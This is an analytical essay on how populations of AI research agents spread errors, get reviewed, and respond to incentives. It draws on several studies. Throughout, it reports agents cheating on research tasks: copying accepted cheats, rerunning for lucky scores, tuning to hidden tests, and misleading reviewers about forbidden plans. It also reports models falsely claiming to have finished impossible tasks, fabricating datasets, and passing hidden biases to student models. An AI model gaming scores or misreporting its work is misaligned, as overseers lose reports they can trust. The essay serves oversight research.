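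All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In research, an instance could take a less obvious shortcut, such as leaving out transcripts that don't fit its conclusion. If its report were then marked as accepted in the shared record, other instances might follow its example.

### A claim that returns as its own confirmation

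False claims can spread without cheating. Suppose one instance reports, after a brief check, that a new model can't tell a simulated office from a real one. A second instance searches the record for support and cites that report. A third finds two reports that agree and describes the point as established. If the reports become public, a later model may learn the claim in training and repeat it from memory, and its answer will look like independent confirmation.

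Suppose a reader starts at even odds and the original check justifies odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the claim, or 75%. Three later reports repeat the claim without testing it. A reader who treats all four as independent will multiply the odds by three each time and reach 81 to 1, or 99%, even though the evidence still supports only 75%.

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that automated research tends to strengthen positive claims. A search for a hypothesis is more likely to find papers that support it than records of failed experiments. Language models then turn mixed evidence into a confident summary, and automated reviewers may prefer fluent and novel claims to well-supported ones. When the results re-enter the literature, the next system starts from a more one-sided record. Chauhan estimates that one pass through these three stages roughly doubles the bias, but this figure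 is the product of three assumed factors and was not measured in a working system.

Human science has the same weakness. Chauhan notes that retracted papers often keep attracting favourable citations. Zollman describes a model in which corrections spread less widely than the original claims because only people who have already accepted a claim take up the correction and pass it on.

An AI population could do better here. Törnberg recommends recording which model produced each claim and linking corrections to the later work that depends on it. A developer can also log everything each instance reads, then use the logs to find every report written by an instance that had a withdrawn claim in its context. No journal can do that for its human readers. But these logs cover only the developer's own systems, and a claim is much harder to trace once it has entered public papers or a new model's training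 data.

### How people learn the same habits

Human scientists learn what counts as acceptable work over years, mostly from supervisors and colleagues. Bad habits can spread the same way, for example when a student sees a laboratory drop awkward data points and still publish. To explain the agents' behaviour, Vaid draws on psychological research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval.

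The process is much faster among instances. A student sees relatively few examples in a year, from people with different backgrounds, while an instance can read hundreds of reports by copies of itself before running its first experiment. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%.

An operator can repair the error equally fast by deleting the bad example, adding a warning to every context and starting again with new instances the same day, while a university department might need years to change its habits. But somebody first has to notice that the example is bad, and the instances that copied it may not point it out.

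## Does speed help correction or outrun it?

A population of AI instances can drop a bad example within hours, but only after someone notices that it is bad. Noticing takes several kinds of work, and AI speeds up some much more than others.

### What gets faster

Coding and analysis have sped up the most. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Ideas also come faster. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés gave an AI agent a problem his team had spent most of a decade on. Within two days the agent returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first was the team's unpublished answer.

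Physical tests have not sped up in the same way, because cells still take time to grow and chemical reactions to finish. In another of Google DeepMind's examples, a Stanford researcher and an AI agent each proposed existing drugs to treat scarring of the liver. Two of the agent's three choices helped and neither of the researcher's two did, but finding this out took experiments on live human liver cells.

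Alignment research has slow steps of its own. Training a large model can take weeks or longer, and observing a month of real use takes a month. After its April study of nine research agents, Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing and running ideas to designing the tests used to evaluate them. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that institutions change over years while models change over months, so a review policy designed for today's models will take effect after newer ones have replaced them.

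Mathematics is the main exception, since a computer can check a formal proof. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes proof, and formalising and checking it took another 17. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the authors intended. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of research agents whose work passed the checker on 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition.

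*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) compares this situation to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far slow steps limit the gain from speeding up the others. If people must do a share h of the work and AI does the rest a times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/a)

Suppose a tenth of the work needs human judgement and AI does the rest a hundred times faster. The whole job then goes about nine times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could make it only ten times faster. The population can go much faster than this if it doesn't wait for people to do their share, but then its work gets less checking.

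### Cheap replication

Speed helps most with checks that human scientists skip because they take too long. When Gao and Xiao had 150 agents analyse the same trading records, the experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The human study it followed took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work.

Gao and Xiao later had agents reanalyze ten published studies in other valid ways to see how much each conclusion depended on its authors' choices. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten. But in two studies, the main conclusion held in none of the alternative analyses, and in five, the authors had called a result robust when their own data showed otherwise. The typical check cost $56 and took about three hours of agent time. The ten studies were not a random sample, and Gao and Xiao stress that experts can disagree about which alternatives are fair, so a fragile result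 isn't necessarily wrong.

Failed experiments also cost little. In the April study, an hour of one agent's work cost Anthropic $22, so 24 hours spent on an idea that doesn't work would cost about $530. A doctoral student can spend a year on such an idea, and then has a reason to present it as a partial success.

Agents can also withdraw a claim quickly. In one of Gusev and Bernal Neira's runs, the agents built a program to produce certified bounds for optimisation problems and reported that it worked on 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent later audited the work and found that the program's checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the checker, retested every record and withdrew the claim. Only 188 of the old bounds passed, and a new run raised the total to 203. All of this happened before any person looked at the work.

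### Repeating work without knowing the answer

Scientists who repeat their own experiment remember the first result and may stop looking for mistakes once the second matches. A colleague can repeat the experiment without knowing the first result, but brings different skills and habits. An operator can run the same AI researcher again with no memory of the first attempt, which is impossible with people.

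Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested agents on 48 papers in economics and political science whose results human checkers had already reproduced. The agents received each paper's data, a description of its methods and its results tables with the numbers removed, and had to write the analysis from scratch. With the three best systems, 85% to 91% of the estimates had the same sign (positive or negative) as the originals. Guessing "positive" every time would have matched 68%. These figures exclude estimates that the agents failed to produce, about a fifth of the total across all the systems tested.

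The researchers had to hide the published results because, in early versions of the experiment, agents that could see them often copied them. Gao and Xiao had the same problem in trial runs, where agents found and copied one another's work until the researchers isolated them. Later in their experiment, Gao and Xiao deliberately showed the agents the five top-rated reports. Most agents that had measured trading volume in dollars switched to counting shares, and most that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports rather than weighing the two methods.

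A new instance may still remember a published result from training. Kohler and colleagues found no significant difference between five papers published before their models' training cutoff and five published after it, but ten papers are too few to rule one out. The problem is smaller for a developer's own new findings, which no existing model has seen.

Repeated runs also show how much a result depends on chance. Kohler and colleagues had two systems analyse 20 of the papers three times each. The overall grade for most tables hardly changed, but in 25% to 32% of comparisons, individual estimates differed by more than the original paper's margin of error.

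### Which errors a copy repeats

Suppose an instance in the imagined project reports that the new model broke fewer rules than its predecessor. The instance may have made a mistake, such as counting some transcripts twice. A second instance that writes its own code is unlikely to make the same mistake, but one that reruns the first instance's code will.

The difference between the models may also have been luck. If chance alone produces such a difference in 5% of experiments, it will do so in two separate experiments only 0.25% of the time. The second experiment needs new conversations, because reanalysing the old ones would include the same chance effects.

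A rerun can also reveal choices that the original paper left out. Kohler and colleagues used an AI system to trace why the agents' results differed from the originals. It attributed the differences to gaps in the papers more often than to mistakes by the agents. These labels are rough, because human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 they checked. One paper did not say which code stood for the Democrats in its data. An agent running Claude guessed 100, and one running GPT-5.4 correctly guessed 200. If both had guessed 100, comparing their results would not have revealed the gap.

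For the same reason, reruns by copies won't test the assumption that the new model can't tell a simulated office from a real one. They will only make the estimated number of violations more precise and the conclusion more convincing.

Replication also requires judgement about what a report leaves out. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) says that current agents struggle with this partly because developers train them heavily on well-defined problems. The paper describes training an agent called Faraday on 310 tasks, each of which is to recreate a missing figure from a published paper. Such training could make agents much better at replication, but copies of the trained agent might still fill the same gap with the same wrong guess.

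### What the logs show

An operator's logs can include every command an instance runs and every result it discards. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how useful such records are. They checked two systems that carry out research and write papers for flaws such as choosing convenient tests or reporting only favourable results. Both systems favoured experiments that scored well on the final test data, even when earlier results were weak. Both also sometimes made up datasets or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in their papers.

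Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to judge whether research contained such flaws. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. The systems are from 2025, so these exact rates may not apply to current ones, but the reason for the improvement still applies, because reviewers can't count discarded experiments that a paper omits.

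Logs are useful only if people interpret them correctly, which can be hard even for the researchers who set up the work. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, studied runs in which four to six Claude agents spent about 16 hours on a research task, saw one another's work and competed on a leaderboard. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions. To find out what the agents were doing, the researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy about its goals. Another model then scored how closely the agent's goals and conduct matched what the researchers wanted.

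These check-ins contradicted the researchers' impressions in both directions. In one run, agents had to teach a model some invented concepts. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought every agent had stayed on task. But one agent had dropped its own experiment to copy a competitor, another had started tuning its work directly to the hidden test, and a third had made more than ten nearly identical submissions so that random variation might give one of them a high score.

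In another task, the agents had to collect evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. They mostly resubmitted the same essay until the AI judge happened to score it higher. The researcher dismissed a second run of this task as worthless, but the check-ins showed that some agents had done real research. One started gathering new data after a restart cleared its context.

In the reruns, copies also repeated both good and bad habits. On a third task, the official test proved too easy, so the agents designed harder ones, and a second set of agents did the same. On the essay task, the two runs used different Claude models, yet both chose the same main evidence without anyone suggesting it: the share of changes to a piece of testing software that were written by Claude. This shows that these models readily think of the idea, but not whether it is good evidence.

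Arcadia's case studies show why even a complete log can be misread, though the studies are few and the check-ins partly depend on agents describing their goals honestly. The agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as the runs went on. Researchers who think they know how a run went may also ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

### Weeks of output, months of review

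The project at Purdue shows how quickly unread work can build up. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran their agents on one machine with subscriptions costing $800 a month. On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. After a few weeks, the agents had produced enough material for 45 papers and eight programmes of laboratory experiments.

Their estimate that a full review would take months assumes three working days for each of the 53 items. At that rate, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months. Nobody has measured how long the review would take, and they think three days is probably too short for a careful check. The agents also kept working, which added more items to review.

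Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2013 study that found average delays of nine to eighteen months between the submission and publication of scientific papers. A journal's queue can stay the same length for years despite such delays, but a queue grows without limit if each week adds several weeks' worth of reviewing. People may then start to approve work they haven't read. When a result took months to produce, researchers had to understand it before they could put their names to it, and agents have removed that safeguard.

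Better models won't necessarily shrink the queue of results waiting to be checked. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that they can help with checking, but may also produce more results that depend on one another, or lead researchers into fields they know less well. In a survey of 637 scientists cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output.

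Agents can do much of the reviewing. They found every known error in Gusev and Bernal Neira's project, including the serious ones, before any person looked. But the two researchers did not independently review the same material, so they can't say how many errors the agents missed.

### A backlog in numbers

Suppose a population produces 2,000 results a week and 5% of them, or 100, are flawed. People have time to review 50 results, which they choose at random. On average, 2.5 of those are flawed. If reviewers detect 80% of the flaws they see, they catch two a week, and the other 98 stay in the record.

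Now suppose an AI screen reads all 2,000 results first. It flags 70 of the 100 flawed ones, about the rate at which the best AI reviewers find planted errors, and wrongly flags 5% of the 1,900 sound ones, or 95. If people spend their 50 reviews on the 165 flagged results, they review about 21 flawed ones and catch the flaws in 17, more than eight times as many as before. But 115 flagged results go unread each week, and more than half of those are sound. The operator must either hold back a growing backlog of mostly sound work or release it with the flaws still in it.

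The operator could have more instances screen the results instead. How much that helps depends on whether they miss the same flaws:

| Number of screens | Flaws left if each screen's misses are unrelated | Flaws left if all screens miss the same 20 | Flaws left if all screens miss the same 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 30 |

The first screen catches 70% of the flaws in every column, so the operator can't tell from its score which column applies. Extra screens will also mistakenly flag more results that are sound.

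The 70% may be too optimistic when the screen and the authors are copies of the same model. Researchers mostly measure detection rates on errors they planted, but the flaws in a real report are ones its author failed to notice. If 60 of the 100 flaws come from assumptions the authors and the screen share, the screen can catch at most 40, however well it did on planted errors. A different model or a physical test might catch some of the other 60.

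Reviewers can estimate how many flaws the authors and the screen both miss by checking a random sample of results without seeing the screen's verdicts. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend regular audits of this kind, with published error rates and a new audit whenever the models change. In the example, ten weeks of reviews would cover 500 results and find about 20 flaws. If the screen had passed 12 of those 20, the operator would know that it was missing a far larger share of real flaws than of planted errors.

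Such an audit works almost as well for a population that produces 200,000 results a week, because its precision depends mainly on the size of the sample. But a sample of 500 will probably miss a flaw that occurs once in 10,000 results, and it can't reveal an assumption that the human reviewers share.

The harm from a delay depends on how the population uses unchecked results. If 5% of results are flawed and each new one relies on five earlier ones, 23% of new results will rest on at least one flawed result. If screening reduces the share of flawed results to 1%, the 23% falls to about 5%.

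An operator can reduce this risk by having people first review the results that support the most other work. In the imagined project, a person would probably learn more by spending the week testing whether the new model recognises the simulated office than by reading fifty of the reports.

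## What takes the place of careers, credit and reputation?

A population of AI instances can check its work often and with little effort, but the checks are useful only if the instances do them honestly and report what they find. Human scientists have a selfish reason to do both. Their careers depend on credit, the recognition colleagues give for published discoveries, and they can lose it if someone exposes a mistake.

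### What credit pays for

The first scientist to make a discovery gets most of the credit, and a rival who was a week behind gets almost none. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), by the philosopher Michael Strevens, explains this rule as a way to spread scientists over different research programmes. Once someone has made a discovery, a second success usually adds little, so society gains little by rewarding it. Scientists who expect to lose a crowded race therefore have a reason to try something else, as the chemists in Kitcher's model do when they switch from X-rays to guessing.

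The rule also encourages scientists to publish, since they get no credit for results they keep secret. And it gives them a reason to care whether their colleagues' results are correct, because work that builds on a false result will probably turn out to be wrong too.

However, human scientists get little reward for work that only checks results. *The Division of Replication Labor* (2022) points out that in the fields with the worst replication problems, confirming other people's results is nobody's explicit job and brings no explicit reward.

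### What credit costs

Credit can also push scientists to publish too early, as Heesen (2018) argues in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*. In Heesen's model, a scientist decides how confident to be in a result before submitting it. Call that confidence p. Greater confidence takes more work, so the number of studies the scientist finishes per year, λ(p), falls as p rises. Journals accept a share β of accurate papers and a share α of erroneous ones. The scientist's expected credit per year is

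C(p) = λ(p) × [βp·cₐ + α(1 − p)·cₑ]

where cₐ is the credit for an accurate paper and cₑ the credit for an erroneous one. The formula for the value to society is the same, except that the value of each kind of paper replaces the credit. Heesen assumes that accurate papers earn credit in proportion to their value, while erroneous papers earn more than they are worth, partly because other scientists often go on citing them after a refutation.

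Suppose a scientist who waits for confidence p before submitting finishes studies at a rate λ(p) = 1 − p², and journals accept 80% of accurate papers and 30% of erroneous ones. Suppose also that a published erroneous paper earns half as much credit as an accurate one, and does half as much harm as an accurate one does good. Society then benefits most if the scientist waits for 63% confidence. But the scientist earns the most credit by submitting at 51%, and finishes about a quarter more studies than at 63%.

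This gap exists only because reviewers accept some erroneous papers. Heesen considers several remedies, including less credit for refuted work and a limit on papers per scientist, and finds that none fully solves the problem. Abolishing peer review wouldn't solve it either, because someone would still have to judge new work before its long-term value was clear.

Poor methods can spread even if no scientist responds to incentives. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 honest laboratories testing hypotheses, of which one in ten was true. Laboratories could publish a new finding only if it was positive. At each step an old laboratory closed, and a new one copied a productive laboratory's methods, with small random changes.

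The model's formulas show how much a laboratory gains by being careless. At the start, each laboratory detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, so 36% of its positive results are false. A laboratory that makes the minimum effort wrongly confirms 67% of false hypotheses and works faster. It publishes almost nine times as many positive results as a laboratory does at the start, and 88% of them are false.

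In Smaldino and McElreath's simulations, effort collapsed, and replication only slowed the decline. A laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what the result had added to its score, and in some runs half of all studies were replications. In a simpler version of the model, careful laboratories could do better on average under these conditions, but some careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores. When the top laboratories have the most imitators, a few lucky careless ones are enough to spread bad methods.

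A later model gave more hopeful results. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) let laboratories put effort into choosing hypotheses as well as testing them. The share of a laboratory's hypotheses that were true rose from 1% with minimum effort to as much as 25% with great effort. Careful methods then spread, because a laboratory that cut its effort tested more false hypotheses and got fewer positive results. Giving every laboratory the better hypotheses regardless of effort didn't have this effect, because effort no longer improved them. Carelessness also remained stable in a field that was already careless enough.

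### When honest motives lead to fraud

These models leave out deliberate fraud, which many people blame on the pursuit of credit. But Bright (2016) argues in *On Fraud* that replacing ambition with a love of truth might not reduce fraud. In Bright's model, each scholar has private evidence for one answer to a question but may publish a different one. The community then settles on an answer based on how many scholars support each.

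Suppose a scholar's experiment favours answer A, but the scholar is convinced that B is true and expects the community to accept whichever answer they publish. A scholar who wants only credit would get it for either answer, so even a small risk of punishment for fraud makes honesty the better choice. A scholar who wants the community to believe the truth has a reason to fake support for B, which Bright calls a noble lie. Whether truth-seekers would commit more fraud overall depends on how often they face such situations.

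If an AI instance trained to care about safety were convinced that a new model was dangerous but its own test found nothing wrong, it might describe the test as inconclusive. A small risk of punishment keeps Bright's credit-seekers honest, but an instance faces no obvious equivalent.

### Training in place of a career

An AI instance has no job or reputation to lose. When a university dismisses a scientist for fraud, it removes someone who might do it again and frightens colleagues who might be tempted. Shutting down a dishonest instance does neither, because the next instance loads the same weights and has no record of what happened. The operator could tell other instances about the case, but in Vaid's experiments about a third of the agents that could see a rejected attempt to cheat went on to cheat.

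The developer can instead change the weights through training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and a grader scores the attempts. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to behave as it did in the high-scoring attempts. The finished model keeps these habits even when nobody is scoring it.

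Training an AI model resembles the selection among laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model more than a scientist's career planning. Attempts vary, some score better than others, and later versions of the AI model inherit what scored well. If work that merely looks right gets a high score, the AI model can learn to produce such work without anyone intending it.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice, so most of the remaining errors are of kinds that reviewers miss.

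For example, suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors. Half are arithmetic slips, of which reviewers catch 90%, and half are doubtful assumptions, of which they catch 10%. Training then removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, leaving five slips and 45 doubtful assumptions. Reviewers used to find 50 errors and now find nine, so the reports seem more than five times as reliable. But the number of errors reviewers miss has fallen only from 50 to 41.

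### Where the comparison with careers breaks down

Scientists look ahead to rewards, so a university can change their conduct by announcing new rules for promotion. A model instance usually gets no reward while it works. Its habits come from earlier training, so an offer of credit will affect it only if that training taught the model to respond to such offers.

Training also changes every copy of a model. A field with bad incentives still contains some careful scientists, whose methods can spread again if the incentives improve. A population of copies may have no careful minority, but a developer that finds a bad habit can try to remove it from all of them with one new version.

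Developers have more control over their graders than journals have over their reviewers. They can give a model tasks whose answers they already know, or tasks with no solution, and reward it for admitting that it failed, whereas journals seldom know the correct answers to the questions that papers address. But a model that learns to be honest on such tasks may not be equally honest in research whose answers nobody knows.

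Stewart and Plotkin's model suggests that rewarding results does less damage when better ideas also produce better results. A small test in Chen and colleagues' August study of automated alignment researchers fits this. A team that began with a survey of earlier research scored 29.4%, and one without it scored 20.7%. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference could be luck.

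### Passing off unfinished work

Bowkis and colleagues cite reports of AI models overselling incomplete work and writing convincing but false proofs. They also cite results that developers published in 2026 on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time. These figures measure different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest.

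Impossible tasks are an extreme case, because an honest attempt can't pass. A scientist with a negative result is in a similar position if journals publish only positive ones. Vaid's experiments showed that models differ in how they respond to such tasks.

### Cheating by automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment researchers found that agents cheated while doing research. The agents had no careers, but they had instructions to pursue a score and could see how other agents' methods ranked.

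In the April study, Wen and colleagues wanted the agents to find ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. Some agents found shortcuts in the data instead. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could score well without using the teacher. Others trained a model repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the version that happened to score best, or used the scoring system to work out hidden answers.

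Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tests resistant to cheating but predicted none of these tricks. Limiting the agents' submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways.

The August study measured how often agents cheated. Chen and colleagues used an automated monitor to search the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review every suspicious case in full. They counted 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. These cases fell into three overlapping groups:

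| What the agent did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Made training data that copied the format of a test | 10 |
| Tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan | 8 |

One agent described rerunning a model as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Scores vary by chance, so if a method's true score is 20 and the standard deviation between runs is 2, the best of ten runs will average about 23. Repeating a run is good practice if the agent reports the average, but reporting only the best score is misleading.

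Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None became the method that Chen and colleagues reported for any of the ten faults. The risk would be greater in a system that adopted whatever scored highest. *Cumulative Advantage and the Incentive to Commit Fraud in Science* (Heesen, 2021) presents a human parallel, a model in which the most successful academics are the most likely to have benefited from fraud.

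The true rate of cheating may be above 2.4%, because the final reviewer was the same model as the agents and might judge the same things acceptable. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder could tamper with the scoring or report only its favourable runs.

The August study had rules to make cheating harder. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, without any results. The system locked the paper and later published it beside the score, so the agent couldn't invent a better explanation afterwards. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another rejected papers that didn't match the code.

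Human scientists can preregister their studies for the same reason, but few institutions could require this for every experiment and check every plan against the code. An operator running AI instances can do both, which partly makes up for the instances' lack of fear of exposure. The published comparisons all kept these rules in place, so they can't show how much cheating the rules prevented.

### Do models admit mistakes more readily?

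An instance has no old paper to defend, so an operator can ask it to refute a result it produced an hour earlier. Replication is neglected in human science, but the operator can assign a hundred instances to it without having to reward them.

The advantage over people may be smaller than it seems, because scientists may be less defensive than their reputation suggests. LSE's *New article by Liam Kofi Bright in Inquiry* (2026) reports that Bright disputes the common belief that academics are especially harsh when reviewing criticism of their own ideas, and explores how credit could make researchers more welcoming to such criticism.

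The experiments by Song and by Roytburg and colleagues found little sign that models are strongly attached to their own work, but there are no direct comparisons of how readily models and scientists concede errors.

Models can also concede too easily. A sycophantic instance will abandon a correct finding when someone objects to it.

Suppose a critic challenges 100 findings, of which 20 are false. An agreeable instance withdraws 18 of the false findings but also 40 of the 80 true ones. The remaining record is 95% accurate, but half of the true findings are gone. A stubborn scientist withdraws six false findings and no true ones, leaving a record that is 85% accurate but contains all 80 true findings. A researcher comparing models with scientists would therefore have to measure how often each withdraws true findings as well as false ones.

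Stubbornness can also help a community, as du Toit's work on continental drift showed. An instance with nothing invested in an idea may drop it after the first good objection, so the operator may have to assign someone to keep defending it.

### Giving operators something to lose

Operators outlast instances and can lose their reputations. Törnberg therefore proposes that identifiable people or organisations should be accountable for what their agents do. Credit would then influence instances indirectly, through the operators who choose, instruct and monitor them.

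One proposal would require operators to earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and to spend them when their agents submit papers. Papers that need more evaluation would require more credits. An operator whose agents produced a thousand papers would then have to supply a matching amount of reviewing.

Törnberg acknowledges that operators might write superficial reviews or collude to approve one another's work, and that the cost could keep newcomers out. The proposed safeguard is to review the reviews. This matters because an operator with thousands of instances can produce reviews as easily as papers. If those instances are all copies of one model, the extra reviews may also miss the same errors.

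Other proposals address problems that credit causes in human science. Editors would keep their authority only while they performed well, and authors could appeal to independent reviewers. Journals would judge a finding's soundness separately from its importance. They could then publish sound replications and negative results even if few people wanted to read them, which would weaken the pressure for positive results in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

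Törnberg suggests testing a rule like this on matched populations. Researchers would give two groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources, but require reviewing in one group and leave it voluntary in the other. They could measure how well each group solved problems with known answers, found planted errors and produced results that outsiders could replicate. They would separately check whether the agents kept to their authorised goals, because a group might do better science while escaping control.

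Törnberg has also built a journal for AI agents, called MoltJournal, to show how such rules could work. Agents use it through a software interface, its rules are in a machine-readable document, and a public log records activities and decisions. It includes required reviewing, separate judgements of soundness and importance, and correction after publication. Törnberg's article gives no results on whether the journal catches more errors. Even if a trial succeeded, the result might not hold for later models, because their training could make them respond differently to the same rules.

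## What takes the place of death, retirement and new generations?

Rewards and rules can lead some researchers to give up a mistake, but others defend it for the rest of their careers. AI instances don't grow old, so if Planck was right that new truths are accepted only after their opponents die, a population of instances needs some other way to get rid of its most persistent errors.

### Does science advance one funeral at a time?

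Planck's remark implies that older scientists resist new theories more than younger ones do. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) conclude that earlier tests have given little support to the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary theory. They cite three such tests, including a 1978 study of age and the acceptance of evolution by David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond.

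The remark also implies that a field changes once its leading figures are gone. Azoulay and colleagues tested this on ordinary research instead of scientific revolutions. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. Using software that groups papers by topic, they found 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently published. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields in which an equally eminent scientist of about the same age was still alive.

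After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted. Everyone else published 8.6% more, which made up for the loss within five years. The number of papers by non-collaborators that later ranked in the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not increase.

Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on different literature. The number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that cited some did not rise. While the star was alive, outsiders apparently stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. Stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Even after the death, fewer outsiders entered if the star's close collaborators could restrict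 access to funding or publication.

The study counts papers and citations, so it can't show that the newcomers corrected anyone's errors, and other sciences may work differently. But it suggests that a field benefits from turnover largely because people with different backgrounds come in, and that replacing old scientists with their own students would not have the same effect.

### Everyone changes at once

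If 3% of the scientists in a field of 400 retire each year and newcomers take their places, 12 people are replaced annually, and replacing half the field takes about 23 years. A developer can replace 400 model instances overnight by loading a new version of the model. If the new version lacks one of the old version's faults, the correction reaches every instance immediately, without waiting for those who resist it to retire or die.

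A new fault spreads in the same way. Suppose that a person or a model training as a researcher has a 10% chance of picking up a certain bad habit. Among 400 people who trained separately, about 40 will have the habit, and the other 360 or so could object. Among 400 copies of one model, there is a 90% chance that none has it and a 10% chance that all do. The average is 40 in both cases, but a copy with the habit never has colleagues without it who could notice the problem.

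The developer can create such a minority by keeping old versions running. Human science has no equivalent, since scientists who have died can't analyse new data. In the imagined project, 40 of the 400 instances could run the previous version and read the same transcripts as the rest. A person would then review the cases where the versions disagree.

Disagreement would show that something had changed between versions, but not which version was right. The older version is usually less capable, so its objections will often be mistaken, and an operator may get used to dismissing them. The two versions may also share faults from the same training text, which would cause no disagreement.

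Clearing an instance's context is an easier kind of turnover. As earlier experiments showed, agents can escape from a poor solution or stop cheating when they restart without their old conversation. An operator could also imitate the death of a star scientist by removing the dominant method from the papers that some instances receive. But those instances would still know the method from training, while the newcomers in Azoulay and colleagues' study had spent their careers reading other work.

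### What one model passes on to the next

Developers often train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, which can pass on more than the text appears to contain. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models, in four steps:

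1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They trained a "student", which was the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

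Although the student had seen only numbers, it often named the teacher's animal. In one of the stronger results, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50%.

According to Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights. The reason is easiest to see for a single small training step. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change d. This changes its output on the number lists by about Jd, where J is a table showing how strongly each output depends on each weight. A step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's then changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that direction and the teacher's own change is

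d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

which is never negative. Copying the numbers therefore pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst leaves them no further away, and whatever else came with the change d tends to follow. If the student starts from different weights, J is different too, and the guarantee disappears.

This argument applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, but the teacher in the animal experiment had only received an instruction. For this case, Jürß and Liò cite a proposal by Camila Blank and colleagues that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, and that training on the teacher's output builds the same shift into the student.

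The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The effect was weak or absent when the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The student that mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers was given the same standard opening instruction as in training. Without that instruction, the figure was 13%. Cloud and colleagues did find the effect reliably in larger OpenAI models, but they used the company's own training service, whose method is not public.

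Number lists are therefore an unreliable way to pass a trait to the next generation, and ordinary prose may be a better one. Jürß and Liò describe experiments in which Andrew Draganov and colleagues had biased models answer open-ended questions concisely, then removed every explicit reference to the subject of the bias. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the bias, even when teacher and student came from different companies. None of the defences the team tried could reliably detect or remove the bias, even when the defender knew what to look for.

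Jürß and Liò had more success examining a whole dataset instead of one answer at a time. They converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for unbiased models' typical answer to the same question, and averaged the results. Then they listed the 20 topics closest to that average. When they had an unbiased version of the teacher for comparison, the list pointed to the right bias 97% of the time and to any given wrong one 7% of the time. When they had only other models for comparison, these figures were 57% and 11%.

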